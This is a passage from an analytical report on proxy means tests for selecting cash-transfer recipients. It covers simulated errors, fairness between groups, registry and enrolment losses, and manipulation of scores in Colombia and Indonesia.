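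They also fitted a formula to poor households only. It missed almost no poor people because it classed nearly everyone as poor. Its error with a 20% quota was 66%, much worse than the ordinary formula's. A regression fitted without better-off households has little information about which traits distinguish them from poor ones. Including the next 20% of the population lowered the error to 55%. More flexible machine-learning models might also improve accuracy, but they use the same kinds of traits.

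### What the errors do to poverty

Error rates don't show how much poverty a programme would remove, so Brown and colleagues simulated cash payments. They set each country's budget equal to the total shortfall of everyone below the poverty line. That budget would end poverty if officials knew every household's consumption and paid each poor household exactly what it lacked. The simulated programmes instead paid the same amount per person to everyone they selected.

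Two simpler schemes had the same budget. One, a basic income, paid every person the same amount. The other, a demographic scorecard, made payments for people who were over 65, widowed, disabled or orphaned, and for up to three children per household.

| Scheme | Poverty rate afterwards (20% before) | Reduction in the poverty gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 17.1% | 20% |
| Demographic scorecard | 17.1% | 20% |
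| Basic formula | 16.3% | 27% |
| Basic formula, quantile regression | 15.5% | 35% |
| Formula with more traits | 15.4% | 35% |

The poverty gap is the average shortfall below the poverty line, counting people above it as having no shortfall. It falls when a poor person becomes less poor, while the poverty rate changes only when someone crosses the line. Brown and colleagues write that the basic income reduced the poverty gap as much as the basic formula did, but the averages in their table show a larger reduction under the formula.

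Brown and colleagues (2018) conclude that no method they studied cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter, even with a budget that could have ended poverty under full information. Selection errors are only part of the reason. The average poor person in these countries was about 25% below the poverty line, so even if a programme divided the budget equally among everyone on a perfect list of the poor, those with larger shortfalls would still be poor. The basic income gave each person about 5% of the poverty line, which was enough only for people just below it.

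The basic formula had the opposite problem of sharing the whole budget among very few people, because Brown and colleagues used the poverty-line rule in this simulation. In Ethiopia it selected 2.3% of the population, and each of them would have received more than twice the poverty line. In Mali it selected a single surveyed household, which wasn't poor, and the poverty rate stayed at 20%. The basic income reduced the poverty rate more than the formula did in Ethiopia, Malawi and Mali, the three countries where the formula selected the smallest share of people.

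The study is therefore stronger evidence against combining least squares with a fixed poverty line than against proxy means tests in general. A quota would have prevented the extreme results in Ethiopia and Mali. But the better formulas still left more than 15% of people poor, less than two percentage points below the poverty rate under the basic income. The comparison also leaves out running costs, which Brown and colleagues expect would favour the simpler schemes.

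### Are these errors acceptable?

Kidd and colleagues call the proxy means test a rationing mechanism and compare it to a lottery in which poorer households hold more tickets, though even the poorest rarely have more than a 40% chance of winning. The comparison fits the simulations of small programmes, in which the formula selected 29% to 43% of the poorest tenth at 10% coverage. In larger programmes, the formula itself gives the poorest households a better chance than the comparison suggests, although mistakes in running a programme can lower it.

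Some of their figures also count exclusions caused by a shortage of places as errors of the formula. In Rwanda, they simulated a programme for 20% of the population, using a formula with an R² of 0.60. Three quarters of the households it selected were in the poorest 40%, but 63% of the poorest 40% got nothing. A perfect formula would still have excluded half of the poorest 40%, because the programme had places for only half of them, and a lottery would have excluded 80%. Kidd and Wylde had warned in 2011 that judging a programme against a target group larger than the programme itself makes it difficult to separate the method's errors from the effect of a small budget.

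Grosh and colleagues, writing for the World Bank, don't dispute that the method has built-in statistical errors. They prefer an ordinary means test where a government can check incomes, and treat proxy means tests and selection by local communities as the usual options where it can't. In their view, a programme with too few places for all the poor will exclude many of them whatever it does, and each place that goes to someone who isn't poor could have gone to a poor person. Reducing inclusion errors in such a programme therefore helps reduce exclusion errors.

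They support this with household surveys on cash programmes in 65 countries. Each dollar spent reduced the poverty gap by about ten cents more when the share of recipients from the poorest fifth was ten percentage points higher. The share of the population that a programme covered was almost unrelated to its effect per dollar. The programmes used many selection methods, so the result supports concentrating money on the poor more than it supports the formula. A programme can greatly reduce the poverty gap per dollar and still miss most of the poor. In Panama, 83% of recipients of conditional cash transfers were in the poorest fifth, and each dollar reduced the poverty gap by 80 cents. But the transfers reached only 7% of the population and about 27% of the poorest fifth.

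Brown and colleagues found that exclusion error predicted the remaining poverty in their nine countries better than inclusion error did. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite conclusion of Grosh and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Brown and colleagues gave every method in a country the same budget, and a high exclusion error usually meant that the formula had given large sums to a few people. Grosh and colleagues compared real programmes of very different sizes and divided their effects by their cost.

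Much of the dispute is about whether to get more money to the poor or to reach every poor person. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are poor and the government has 100,000 to spend. A basic income pays everyone 100, so the poor receive 20,000 in total. Under a formula with 200 places and an error of 51%, 98 poor people and 102 others receive 500 each. The poor then receive 49,000 in total, but 102 poor people receive nothing.

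Both sides could accept every number in this example and still disagree about the formula. Someone who wants as much of the money as possible to reach the poor will choose it, while someone who believes that every poor person has a right to support will object to the 102 who get nothing. Kidd and colleagues argue on these grounds that the method cannot comply with human rights. Grosh and colleagues acknowledge that human rights frameworks put very heavy weight on avoiding exclusion, but they don't think such frameworks rule out selective programmes.

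The same difference in aims affects how each side judges the alternatives. Kidd and colleagues want governments to build benefits around stages of life, such as child grants and old-age pensions. Grosh and colleagues checked how well having young children identifies a household as poor, and found no country in which more than half of the households with young children were poor. In Burundi, 68% of poor households had young children, and 49% of households with young children were poor. In The Gambia, the figures were 90% and 5%. A child grant there would reach nearly all poor households, but about 95% of the households receiving it would not be poor. Grosh and colleagues consider that a very high inclusion error, while Kidd and colleagues see such benefits as entitlements for everyone and so don't consider it a mistake to pay them to better-off families.

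The most important factual disagreement is over whether the budget would stay the same without the formula. In the example, a basic income would need about two and a half times the budget to deliver as much to the poor as the formula does. Kidd and Wylde argue that voters pay more for programmes that include the middle class. They report that many of the largest programmes using proxy means tests cost no more than 0.4% of national income, while many universal pensions cost more than 1%. That gap would be large enough, but it doesn't show that a government that dropped its formula would find the extra money. Countries with universal pensions may be richer, or their voters may be more willing to support the elderly than the poor. Grosh and colleagues consider the evidence that wider programmes attract larger budgets rather weak, partly because the theory behind it assumes that people vote only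 for what they would receive.

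## Which regions and households are missed most?

A proxy means test is most likely to leave out a poor household whose traits are typical of richer ones. A woman in Soacha, a built-up municipality next to Bogotá, told interviewers that she had applied several times for Familias en Acción, then Colombia's main cash transfer. She said officials had looked over her tidy rented apartment and told her she was rich. Her score in Sisbén, the registry that Colombian programmes use to select recipients, put her in a group that did not qualify. *Colombia Case Study*, by García, Galeano and León, also quotes a researcher who thinks extreme poverty is harder to detect in places like Soacha because the better surroundings affect the survey answers.

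The woman may have been wrong about the apartment. A former planning official told García and colleagues that housing now has almost no weight in the score, which instead estimates how much a household could earn. Another woman from Soacha lost the transfer when her score rose sharply, and thought technical training was now enough to make a family look well off. In both accounts, a poor household had something that usually goes with a higher income.

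A proxy means test can miss much of a group whose members are poorer than their traits suggest. Least squares makes the prediction errors average zero across the whole survey and within any group that has its own indicator in the formula, such as a region. The errors need not average zero within groups that have no indicator, which might include tenants or recent migrants. Suppose a formula overestimates one small group's consumption by 22%, or 0.2 in log consumption, which has a standard deviation of 0.6. If the formula has an R² of 0.5, 30% of households are poor and the programme has places for 30%, the share of the group's poor households that it misses rises from 36% to about 60%.

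An auditor can check for this kind of bias by comparing average predicted and actual consumption in each group. But this comparison can miss the bias if the reference survey includes too few members of the group. A contractor who had worked on the current version of Sisbén told García and colleagues that the survey used to train it under-represents some groups.

### One cutoff for towns and villages

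Even a formula whose predictions are right on average in every group can miss a much larger share of poor households in one group than in another. Suppose 500 households live in towns, where 15% are poor, and 500 live in villages, where 45% are poor. Consumption follows a bell curve with the same spread in each region, and the formula explains half of the variation within each. The programme enrols the 300 households with the lowest scores.

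The test selects 50 urban households, of which 30 are poor, and 250 rural households, of which 175 are poor. It misses 60% of the urban poor and 22% of the rural poor. It misses a larger share in towns because its predictions are pulled towards the average of similar households. That average is only just above the poverty line in villages but well above it in towns, so many poor urban households get a prediction above the cutoff.

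The ministry could divide the 300 places differently while keeping the same formula:

| How the programme fills 300 places | Urban places | Rural places | Exclusion error (urban, rural) | Inclusion error (urban, rural) | Poor households selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | 50 | 250 | 60%, 22% | 40%, 30% | 205 |
| Regional quotas equal to the number of poor | 75 | 225 | 47%, 28% | 47%, 28% | 203 |
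| Cutoffs that equalise exclusion errors | 107 | 193 | 35%, 35% | 54%, 24% | 195 |
| Cutoffs that equalise inclusion errors | 32 | 268 | 72%, 19% | 32%, 32% | 203 |

The single cutoff reaches the largest number of poor households, because each place goes to the remaining household most likely to be poor. Equalising exclusion errors reaches about 5% fewer poor households, and more than half of the urban recipients are then not poor. Equalising inclusion errors barely reduces the total number of poor households reached, but it leaves out 72% of the urban poor.

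None of these rules equalises both errors. The equation that links the two errors to coverage and the poverty rate also holds within each region, so both errors can be the same in towns and villages only if coverage is proportional to the poverty rate. The regional quotas meet that condition, but their errors are still 47% in towns and 28% in villages, because a small group is harder to pick out than a large one. To bring the urban error down to 28%, the formula would need an R² of about 0.81 in towns, compared with 0.5 in villages. Even then, the programme would select 23% of non-poor households in villages but only 5% in towns, which some people would also consider unfair.

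The formula looks more even-handed when compared with a lottery. Under the regional quotas, a lottery's error would be 85% in towns and 55% in villages, and the formula removes 44% of the lottery's errors in towns and 50% in villages. It therefore improves on a lottery nearly as much in towns as in villages, but a poor urban family is still much more likely than a poor rural one to get nothing.

Making error rates more equal may often reduce accuracy only slightly. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) found almost no loss of accuracy in the policy problems it studied. The 5% loss in the example is larger, but the example's poverty rate is three times as high in one region as in the other.

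### Regional formulas, quotas and cutoffs

Fitting a separate formula for each region corrects a regional bias and lets the weights differ between regions. Grosh and colleagues describe how Colombia has divided its Sisbén formula more finely over time. The first version used a single national formula, and the second used one for urban areas and one for rural areas. The third had separate formulas for 14 cities, other urban areas and rural areas. The fourth uses machine-learned models that differ by department and between urban and rural areas.

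Using separate formulas for smaller areas can help a lot if there is enough data. In simulations for Indonesia, accuracy improved with each move from a single national formula to urban and rural, then provincial, then district formulas. The largest gain came from the last step, which replaced 71 provincial formulas with 500 district ones. Indonesia could do this because it runs large surveys every year and analysts could pool several of them. In a country with a single survey of 10,000 households, 500 formulas would have an average of only 20 households each, far too few to set the weights reliably.

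Separate formulas for towns and villages would not close the gap between them in the table, because the single formula's predictions are already right on average in both. A ministry that wants to reach more of the urban poor without adding programme places has to move some of those places from villages to towns.

Regional quotas do this openly. Chile's Securities and Opportunities programme has a fixed number of places in each commune, and Brazil has used municipal quotas in programmes with limited budgets. Both countries rank families by income, not by a proxy formula. Quotas stop a poor region from taking nearly all the places, but two families with the same score can get different decisions because they live on opposite sides of a boundary. The ministry also needs a good estimate of poverty in every region to set the quotas.

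Separate cutoffs raise the same objection about unequal treatment. The Palestinian Authority used separate cutoffs for Jerusalem, the West Bank and Gaza. Grosh and colleagues report that cutoffs based on local poverty lines, together with local indicators in the formula, gave better results there and in Honduras, Kenya and Mexico. Such cutoffs are easiest to defend when they correct for prices, since a family in an expensive city needs more money for the same standard of living. An analyst can make the same correction by adjusting consumption for local prices before fitting the formula, and then use a single cutoff.

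Setting a different cutoff for each group to equalise error rates is harder to defend to a family that loses its place, because the place may go to a family with higher predicted consumption. It also makes the decision depend on the group, which conflicts with another common idea of fairness. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a review of formal fairness principles, calls this idea "blinding" and describes it as limiting the effect of demographic traits on decisions.

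High accuracy across a whole country can also come partly from telling towns apart from villages. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) tested maps that predict the wealth of small areas from satellite images. In a simulated programme for the poorest 20% of areas nationwide, the maps identified 54% to 71% of those areas, depending on the country. When the programme was limited to urban areas, they identified 46% to 65% of the poorest 20%, and when it was limited to rural areas, 38% to 73%. In the Philippines and the United States, using the maps also made the rural share of aid two to three percentage points too large. The maps rank places, not households, but an auditor could check a proxy means test in the same way by measuring its errors within each region.

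### Large families and people living alone

For different types of household, the gap can begin before anyone fits a formula. Dividing consumption by the number of members treats a baby's needs as equal to an adult's and assumes that six people save nothing by sharing a stove. An equivalence scale replaces the number of members with an adjusted size:

adjusted size = (adults + α × children)^θ

Here α (alpha) is a child's needs as a share of an adult's, and θ (theta) is below 1 if people save money by living together. Setting both to 1 gives consumption per person. An α of 0.5 with a θ of 1 counts each child as half an adult, while an α of 1 with a θ of 0.5 gives the square root of household size. Grosh and colleagues write that most economists accept the reasons for such a scale but have not agreed on the numbers.

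In a hypothetical country, a couple with two children counts as poor if it consumes less than 8,800 currency units a year. The next table compares a widow who lives alone on 2,600 with a couple and their four children who live on 12,000.

| Way of counting | Poverty line per unit of adjusted size | Widow | Family of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | 2,200 | 2,600, not poor | 2,000, poor |
| Each child as half an adult | 2,933 | 2,600, poor | 3,000, not poor |
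| Square root of household size | 4,400 | 2,600, poor | 4,899, not poor |

The family is poor only under the first method, and the widow only under the other two. All three methods give the same result for the couple with two children, so a ministry that tested the methods only on a typical family would see no difference.

A fitted formula reproduces whichever method the analyst chose. Suppose one of its traits is the logarithm of household size. Switching from consumption per person to the square-root scale then adds exactly 0.5 to the weight on that trait, because

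log(consumption ÷ √size) = log(consumption ÷ size) + 0.5 × log(size)

Every other weight and every household's prediction error stay the same, so better data or a better algorithm can't settle whether the widow or the family should come first. If an auditor uses the square-root scale to check a formula fitted to consumption per person, the formula will seem to miss many people living alone and to select too many large families.

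The choice also affects people who are poor under either method. Counting per person lowers the measured poverty rate among people who live alone and raises it among large families. As with towns and villages, a common cutoff then tends to miss a larger share of the poor in the group with the lower poverty rate.

Poverty seems to be less common among older people than among children. Grosh and colleagues cite a global estimate that 19.5% of people under 18 lived on less than $1.90 a day, compared with 9.5% of prime-age adults and 7.0% of people aged 60 and over. In that research, poverty was more common among children than among adults under every equivalence scale tested. In most of the twelve sub-Saharan countries in another study, older people were no poorer than other groups.

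Proxy means tests can miss poor older people even where the poverty rate is low. Someone who bought a solid house and a fridge while working may still have both after the income has gone, so their score may overstate how well off they are. A special formula may not help much, as Brown and colleagues found when they fitted one for households with elderly or disabled members.

### Families inside other households

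Formulas that use features of the home also misjudge families who have moved in with someone else. Grosh and colleagues point out that such a family usually gets a score based on its host's home, even if the two families keep their money separate. Live-in domestic staff and their children who share an employer's address have the same problem. In Quibdó, a city in western Colombia, a woman told García and colleagues that her unemployed sister could no longer pay rent and had moved into a room in her house. The unemployed woman could not get the transfer because Sisbén now treated her as part of her sister's household.

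Splitting the household into two applicants would help, but this is harder for a proxy means test than for an income test, because an official can count the sister's income separately but can't divide the housing that both sisters share. Grosh and colleagues also cite limited evidence of poverty among women and children in families that aren't poor overall. A score for the whole household can't detect this.

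Changing a formula can shift aid between types of household on a large scale. Georgia's formula combines an estimate of consumption with a "needs index", which estimates how many adult equivalents a household contains. The government revised both parts before introducing a new version in 2015, and analysts worked out who would gain and lose:

| Household type | Share of all households | Share of newly eligible | Share of newly ineligible |
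|---|---|---|---|
| No children | 44% | 22% | 79% |
| Three or more children | 9% | 28% | 5% |
| Headed by a woman | 26% | 29% | 38% |
| Rural | 51% | 77% | 72% |

The new formula clearly favoured large families over households without children. Households headed by women were over-represented among both winners and losers, but more so among the losers. The figures don't show which formula was fairer, since that depends on how poor these households were. But the government could see from them who was about to lose money, and it introduced compensation for single pensioners, people with disabilities and people displaced from their homes.

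### Comparing groups in Costa Rica and Colombia

Published comparisons of errors between groups seem to be rare. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* cites five studies of how accurately proxy means tests identify the poor in Africa, Asia and Latin America. For fairness it cites only a 2020 conference paper by Noriega-Campero and colleagues. Nobody seems to have counted how many official evaluations report errors by group. Grosh and colleagues advise analysts to simulate a new formula's results for groups such as rural households, households headed by women and older people living alone, but ministries may not follow this advice.

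The conference paper compares existing eligibility rules with machine-learned ones in Costa Rica and Colombia. It calculates exclusion and inclusion errors using the standard denominators, according to Gonzales Martinez and Cooray, who use the same formulas. *How to Harness the Power of Data and Inference*, a chapter of Grosh and colleagues' book, draws on this paper and a related study. The chapter reports that machine learning combined with new data cut both errors from around 30% to 24% in Costa Rica, and from around 38% to 28% in Colombia.

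Slides by one of the paper's co-authors, *tax data for social good* (Pentland, 2021), report a somewhat smaller improvement for Colombia. Each error fell by 21% at a constant budget, compared with the 26% reduction implied by a drop from 38% to 28%. According to the slides, 920,000 poor people would gain access. If that is 21% of those previously excluded, the old rule excluded about 4.4 million.

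Noriega Campero (2019), in *Human and artificial intelligence in decision systems for social development*, a doctoral thesis on the same work, found that despite these gains, the machine-learned rules created disparities between population subgroups, as the existing rules did. The example of towns and villages shows why greater accuracy may not remove such disparities. If the formula's R² rose from 0.5 to 0.6 in both regions, the exclusion error under a single cutoff would fall from 60% to 51% in towns and from 22% to 20% in villages, narrowing the gap by less than a fifth.

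Noriega Campero proposed a decision-support tool that would let different social institutions design their own fair rules. The tool could show an institution the trade-offs of each option, but the institution would still have to decide which errors to equalise and between which groups.

### Who missed Familias en Acción

García and colleagues used a national survey from 2023, the last year of Colombia's Familias en Acción, to estimate who the programme left out. Their study was part of a three-country project by the American Institutes for Research (AIR). Among families with children below the country's extreme poverty line, 79% did not report receiving the transfer, though some may have received it and known it by another name. The figure fell to 71% when García and colleagues also counted the programme's replacement and a payment introduced during the pandemic.

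They published the characteristics of recipients and non-recipients, which can be used to calculate an exclusion error for each group. The table shows these errors for families with children in extreme poverty. Its last column comes from their regression, which compares families that are alike in other recorded ways, such as the number of children and the type of municipality.

| Group | Exclusion error | Exclusion error for other families | Difference in the chance of receiving the transfer, similar families |
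|---|---|---|---|
| Head is a woman | 79% | 80% | +0.7 points |
| Head is Indigenous | 80% | 79% | −5.6 points |
| Head is Afro-Colombian | 74% | 80% | −1.0 point |
| Lives in a rural area | 75% | 83% | −5.5 points |
| Head is a migrant | 98% | 78% | −10.4 points |
| Head has no identity document | 99% | 78% | −5.9 points |

The programme reached a larger share of poor families in rural areas than in urban ones, partly because it concentrated on small municipalities. But within municipalities of the same category, rural families were less likely than urban ones to receive it. An auditor who reported only one of these results would give a misleading picture of rural exclusion.

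Households headed by women did slightly better than others on both measures. Enrolling was still hard for many of the women interviewed, who described long queues and repeated refusals. The differences of about one percentage point in the table may be due to chance. García and colleagues mark nearly all their results as statistically significant, but their tables list more than a million observations for some groups. These are apparently the families that the survey represents, not the much smaller number interviewed. Counting them this way would make the results look far more certain than they are.

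The very poorest also did worse than those just above them. The poorest tenth of households contained 10.2% of recipients, the second tenth 18.0% and the sixth 10.3%. These figures must be shares of recipients, because they add up to 100% across the ten groups, although García and colleagues describe them as coverage rates. The ranking is the same either way. Some households in the poorest tenth may have had an unusually bad month or understated their income to the survey, so the formula may not have misjudged everyone it left out.

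The gap for Indigenous families can't come mainly from the Sisbén formula, because the programme identified them from lists kept by their own communities. *Transferencias monetarias, pobreza y desigualdad*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a similar gap in Latin America and the Caribbean, where Indigenous peoples and children are under-represented among cash transfer recipients relative to their poverty rates. Brazil selects families by declared income without a proxy formula, yet AIR's *Targeting Mechanisms and Exclusion Errors in Cash Transfer Programs* (2026) lists Indigenous peoples and quilombola communities, which descend from people who escaped slavery, among those missed.

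García and colleagues had no access to the Sisbén scores, so they could not separate families that the score had rejected from families that qualified but never enrolled. Many Venezuelan migrants never receive a score, because Sisbén requires valid identification and at least six months at a permanent address, and they lack papers and pay for lodgings by the day.

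## What errors arise outside the formula?

Before a formula can select a poor household, someone has to list and interview it. Once selected, the household still has to enrol and collect its money. It can drop out at any of these steps. An auditor who tests the formula against a reference survey won't notice these dropouts, because the survey records the traits of every household in the sample.

The losses multiply:

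share of poor households paid = listed × interviewed × scored as eligible × enrolled × paid

Each term is the share of poor households that get through that step, out of those that got through the previous one. The next table applies invented rates to 1,000 poor households.

| Step | Share that gets through | Left with a perfect formula | Left with a formula that misses 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 80% | 800 | 800 |
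| Interviewed | 95% | 760 | 760 |
| Scored as eligible | 100% or 64% | 760 | 486 |
| Enrolled | 90% | 684 | 438 |
| Paid | 95% | 650 | 416 |

Even with a perfect formula, 35% of poor households would receive no money because of errors elsewhere in the programme. With the ordinary formula, 58% receive none, although testing it against a survey would show an exclusion rate of only 36%. If the programme accepts everyone below a fixed line, listing every household would raise the number paid from 416 to 520 out of 1,000 poor households. Reducing the formula's own error from 36% to 31% would raise it only to 448.

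### Households missing from the registry

Interviewing every household in a country is expensive, so most registries leave some out. *Hit and Miss* (Kidd and Athias, 2020) reports that interviewers reached 85% of households in Pakistan but only 40% in Indonesia. Indonesia's 2015 survey still cost US$100 million.

When only a short list of households is interviewed, the people who draw up the list may have more influence than the formula over who is selected. For Indonesia's cash transfers of 2005 and 2008, village leaders largely decided whom to interview, and nearly every household interviewed qualified. Only about half of the households below the poverty line received the 2008 transfer.

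The government tried to reduce the leaders' influence when it built a single registry for the poorest 40%. It used the 2010 census to predict every household's consumption and put about 27 million households on a list for interviews. Officials then removed 7.7 million households that communities considered not poor and 2.6 million that interviewers couldn't find, and they added 8.4 million that communities suggested. The final registry held about 25 million. Because the first list also relied on a prediction, a poor household whose traits made it look better off could miss its interview for the same reason that it might later have failed the test.

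*Finding the Poor vs. Measuring their Poverty* (Bah, Bazzi and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) measured how much these gaps mattered. Matching the registry to an independent consumption survey showed whether a poor household was missing from the registry or had a score that was too high. If interviewers had visited every household, the exclusion error among the poorest tenth would have fallen by about a third. Visiting every household in only the poorest half of regions would have reduced it less. Adding hard-to-observe valuables to the scoring data would have cut exclusion by only 2% to 10%. In the districts studied, the extra interviews would have cost about 11% of the additional benefits that the poorest 30% would receive each year.

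This is good evidence that Indonesia's list was a bigger problem than the lack of those particular data, but it doesn't show that listing always matters more than scoring. Bah and colleagues tested one modest improvement to the ranking, their survey covered only some areas, and a registry that already reaches 85% of households has less to gain from more interviews.

In Ecuador, interviewers concentrated on areas that officials considered poor. Palacio Ludeña (2021), in *Decoding the protocol*, points out that this can miss domestic workers and builders who live where they work, often in richer neighbourhoods. A registry organised around fixed homes also tends to miss homeless people, migrants and workers who move often. Officials chose the areas for the 2018 registry using the 2010 census, although a 2016 earthquake had forced many people in the north-west to move.

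Analysts scored the 2018 data with machine learning, and officials told Palacio Ludeña that the new method reduced both kinds of error. But it could not score families whom the interviewers had never visited. Palacio Ludeña interviewed officials and also conducted more than 30 interviews with carers and current or former recipients in two southern cities. These interviews explain how the registry loses people but can't show how many it loses.

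### Enrolment and payment

A household with a low enough score may still lack the papers to enrol. In Ecuador, an elderly street vendor told Palacio Ludeña that officials had asked for an identity card and a disability card. She had neither, and they did not register her.

Kenya's subsidised health insurance for poor households, which began in 2020/21, also failed to fully cover some people after selecting them. County governments largely chose the beneficiaries themselves, so a national formula was not the main obstacle. Maritim (2026) found that delays in recording fingerprints or other biometric data left some households only partly enrolled. Some members had cover while their dependants did not, and some beneficiaries did not know about the scheme. An audit that relied on the list of selected households would have counted all of these people as covered. Maritim interviewed 23 officials,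 health workers and others involved in the scheme, but did not estimate how many people missed out at each step.

### Lowered scores in Colombia

Errors in a registry can also be deliberate. Colombia's first Sisbén, which ran from 1994 to 2003, scored each family from 0 (poorest) to 100 (richest). Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Municipal officials organised the interviews and processed the answers.

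Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to these officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010; journal version 2011), Camacho and Conover examined the records of about 18 million people and found that, from 1998 on, far more families scored just below the cutoff of 47 than just above it. A real change in living standards would be unlikely to stop exactly at 47. They found no such difference in scores they calculated from household surveys for 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people's answers did not affect their benefits.

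They then recalculated the official scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so somebody had usually changed the answers rather than the final score, and an auditor who only checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong. Repeated answers were a better clue. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were almost identical to those of other families interviewed in the same municipality and month, and 97% of these people scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews covering about 45,000 people on a single day, all of whom scored 31 although they lived in different neighbourhoods.

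Local politics seems to have played a part. Before officials had the formula, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose ahead of mayoral elections. Later, the jump at the cutoff was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral races, but only in the six months before an election.

Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. It is unclear how many of them were not poor, because the registry did not measure consumption. Some may have been poor people whom the formula would have rejected, and Camacho and Conover accept that lowering their scores could have done good. A false score mainly adds an inclusion error when the cutoff is fixed, but under a quota it also takes a place from another household.

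### Hidden televisions in Indonesia

A family might also avoid buying things that count against it in the test. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this in an experiment across all 34 Indonesian provinces. In 2015 the government was preparing to interview 25 million households for its registry. It randomly chose which provinces' households would be asked whether they had a flat-screen television and which would be asked how many rooms they had. A second random draw decided whether a province's households were asked about mobile phone SIM cards or their toilet.

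About six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four items. In the provinces with the television question, the share of households that reported owning a flat-screen television was 1.7 percentage points (about 15%) lower. The difference had disappeared a year later. The other three questions had no detectable effect.

Shops' figures showed no fall in television sales, which would have had to drop by 61% to explain the survey result. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 96% of the apparent fall in ownership came from families not reporting their televisions.

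The experiment could not show how many families lied in the registry interviews, because the government had included the question about televisions in only some provinces. Some families apparently hid their televisions from the separate survey too, even though it had no connection with benefits. Analysts fit formulas to surveys of this kind, so false answers could also distort the formulas' weights.

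### Why the two studies differ

Camacho and Conover studied records controlled by officials who knew the weights, could change thousands of answers at once and might win votes by doing so. Banerjee and colleagues studied families who did not know the formula and could only guess that owning a television mattered, though the final formula did not use that question. Changing an answer in a database is easy, whereas a family that avoids buying a television has to live without one. The findings are compatible, and both suggest that people will change a household's record more readily than the household will change how it lives.

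Banerjee and colleagues think complex, secret formulas help keep real behaviour from changing. Their experiment could not test this, because no province had a published formula. In Colombia, the timing of the jump is strong evidence that officials used the formula once they had it. The government kept the formula secret when it introduced the second Sisbén in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating that version too. Secrecy probably makes precise, large-scale manipulation harder without stopping families from hiding things that look valuable.

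Keeping the formula secret also prevents people from checking their own scores. In *Experimenting with poverty*, a report for the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, Lopez (2020) describes how the planning department refused a request for details of the fourth Sisbén formula, partly on the grounds that disclosure might encourage fraud. The department had compared the registry with pension and health records and marked 653,000 cases for verification because people appeared to have high incomes or to have died. Fraud had not been proven in these cases, and a poor family could lose its benefits because of a wrong match. Lopez also reports that many people refused interviews for fear that their scores would change, even though refusing could now exclude them from the registry.

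### Avoiding formal jobs

Eligibility rules may affect work more than they affect purchases. Indonesia made temporary cash payments to poor households in 2005, 2008 and 2013 after cutting fuel subsidies. The first round used a standard proxy means test. The later rounds also used information on employment and occupation, as well as community consultation.

In *Does Social Assistance Disincentivise Employment, Job Formality, and Mobility?*, Pritadrajati used a survey that recorded people's work year by year to compare recipients with similar people who did not receive the money. After the later rounds, employment and formal employment each fell by about two percentage points among recipients. In relative terms, employment fell by only 2% but formal employment fell by 8%, because it was much less common to begin with. After the 2005 round, formal employment rose, but not until two years later.

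*Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati 2026) reports that recipients became less likely to take formal jobs but no more likely to leave them, and that the effects were short-lived. The likely reason is that families near the cutoff feared losing future aid if they took a job with visible earnings. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings.

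The Indonesian evidence for this explanation is indirect. The three payments came during different economic crises, and recipients may not have known how the government used information about their jobs. The extra money could also have reduced the need to look for work, although a review of seven randomised trials in six countries found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage work.

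Inclusion and exclusion errors don't capture the harm done when people turn down work to keep a transfer. If a woman refuses a factory job to protect her family's transfer, the family stays poor and an audit counts the payment as correct.

### Programmes in operation

In simulations, the agency interviews every household, records its traits correctly and pays everyone the formula selects. Kidd and Athias, writing for the consultancy Development Pathways, used household surveys to see who actually received benefits. They examined 42 schemes and registries in 25 countries. Among the 25 schemes and registries that covered less than a quarter of the people they were meant for, 12 had exclusion errors above 70% and five had errors above 90%. These 25 used several selection methods, not only proxy means tests.

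The next table compares three programmes that use proxy means tests with Kidd and Wylde's simulations at similar coverage. The error figure for Indonesia comes from an earlier study that Kidd and Athias cite.

| Programme | Coverage | Exclusion error in operation | Error of a lottery | Simulated errors at similar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juntos, Peru | 16% | 46% | 84% | 52–61% |
| Program Keluarga Harapan, Indonesia | 5% | 93% | 95% | 64–75% |
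| Mi Bono Seguro, Guatemala | 7% | 96% | 93% | 57–75% |

The Indonesian and Guatemalan programmes did about as badly as a lottery, and far worse than the simulations suggest. However, the World Bank has reported that 70% of the Indonesian programme's recipients were in the poorest 40% of the population. Juntos did better than the simulations suggest.

The gap between actual and simulated error can't all be attributed to poor administration, because the simulations used different formulas from the real programmes and, except for Indonesia, covered different countries. The simulations also scored and checked households with the same survey, whereas a real programme may have interviewed its recipients years earlier, and some will have become richer or poorer since. A programme with 5% coverage has few recipients in a national survey, so any estimate of its error rate is imprecise. Kidd and Athias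 dropped several schemes for this reason.

Kidd and Athias's method can also hide losses at enrolment. They assume that a programme reaching 10% of households was meant for the poorest 10%. Suppose a programme has money for 200 of 1,000 households but enrols only 100, because the other 100 never complete the paperwork. If 50 of those enrolled belong to the poorest 100 households and 30 to the next 100, Kidd and Athias would report an exclusion error of 50%. Measured against the poorest 200 households, the error is 60%.

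The four universal schemes in the review give a rough idea of how many eligible people a programme misses without a poverty score. All had exclusion errors below 10%, and Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's child benefit had errors below 2%. Some middle-income countries can therefore enrol and pay nearly everyone eligible when the rule is simple. But these figures don't show what a well-run proxy means test could achieve, because proving a person's age is much easier than assessing a household's poverty.

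### Complaints and appeals

Complaints can reveal problems that a survey misses, such as an office that turns people away or a record that lists a dead relative as a household member. But people have to know about a decision before they can complain about it. Most of the former recipients whom Palacio Ludeña met in Ecuador in 2013 learned from an error message at a cash machine that they had lost the transfer. Some got a text message telling them that others needed the money more.

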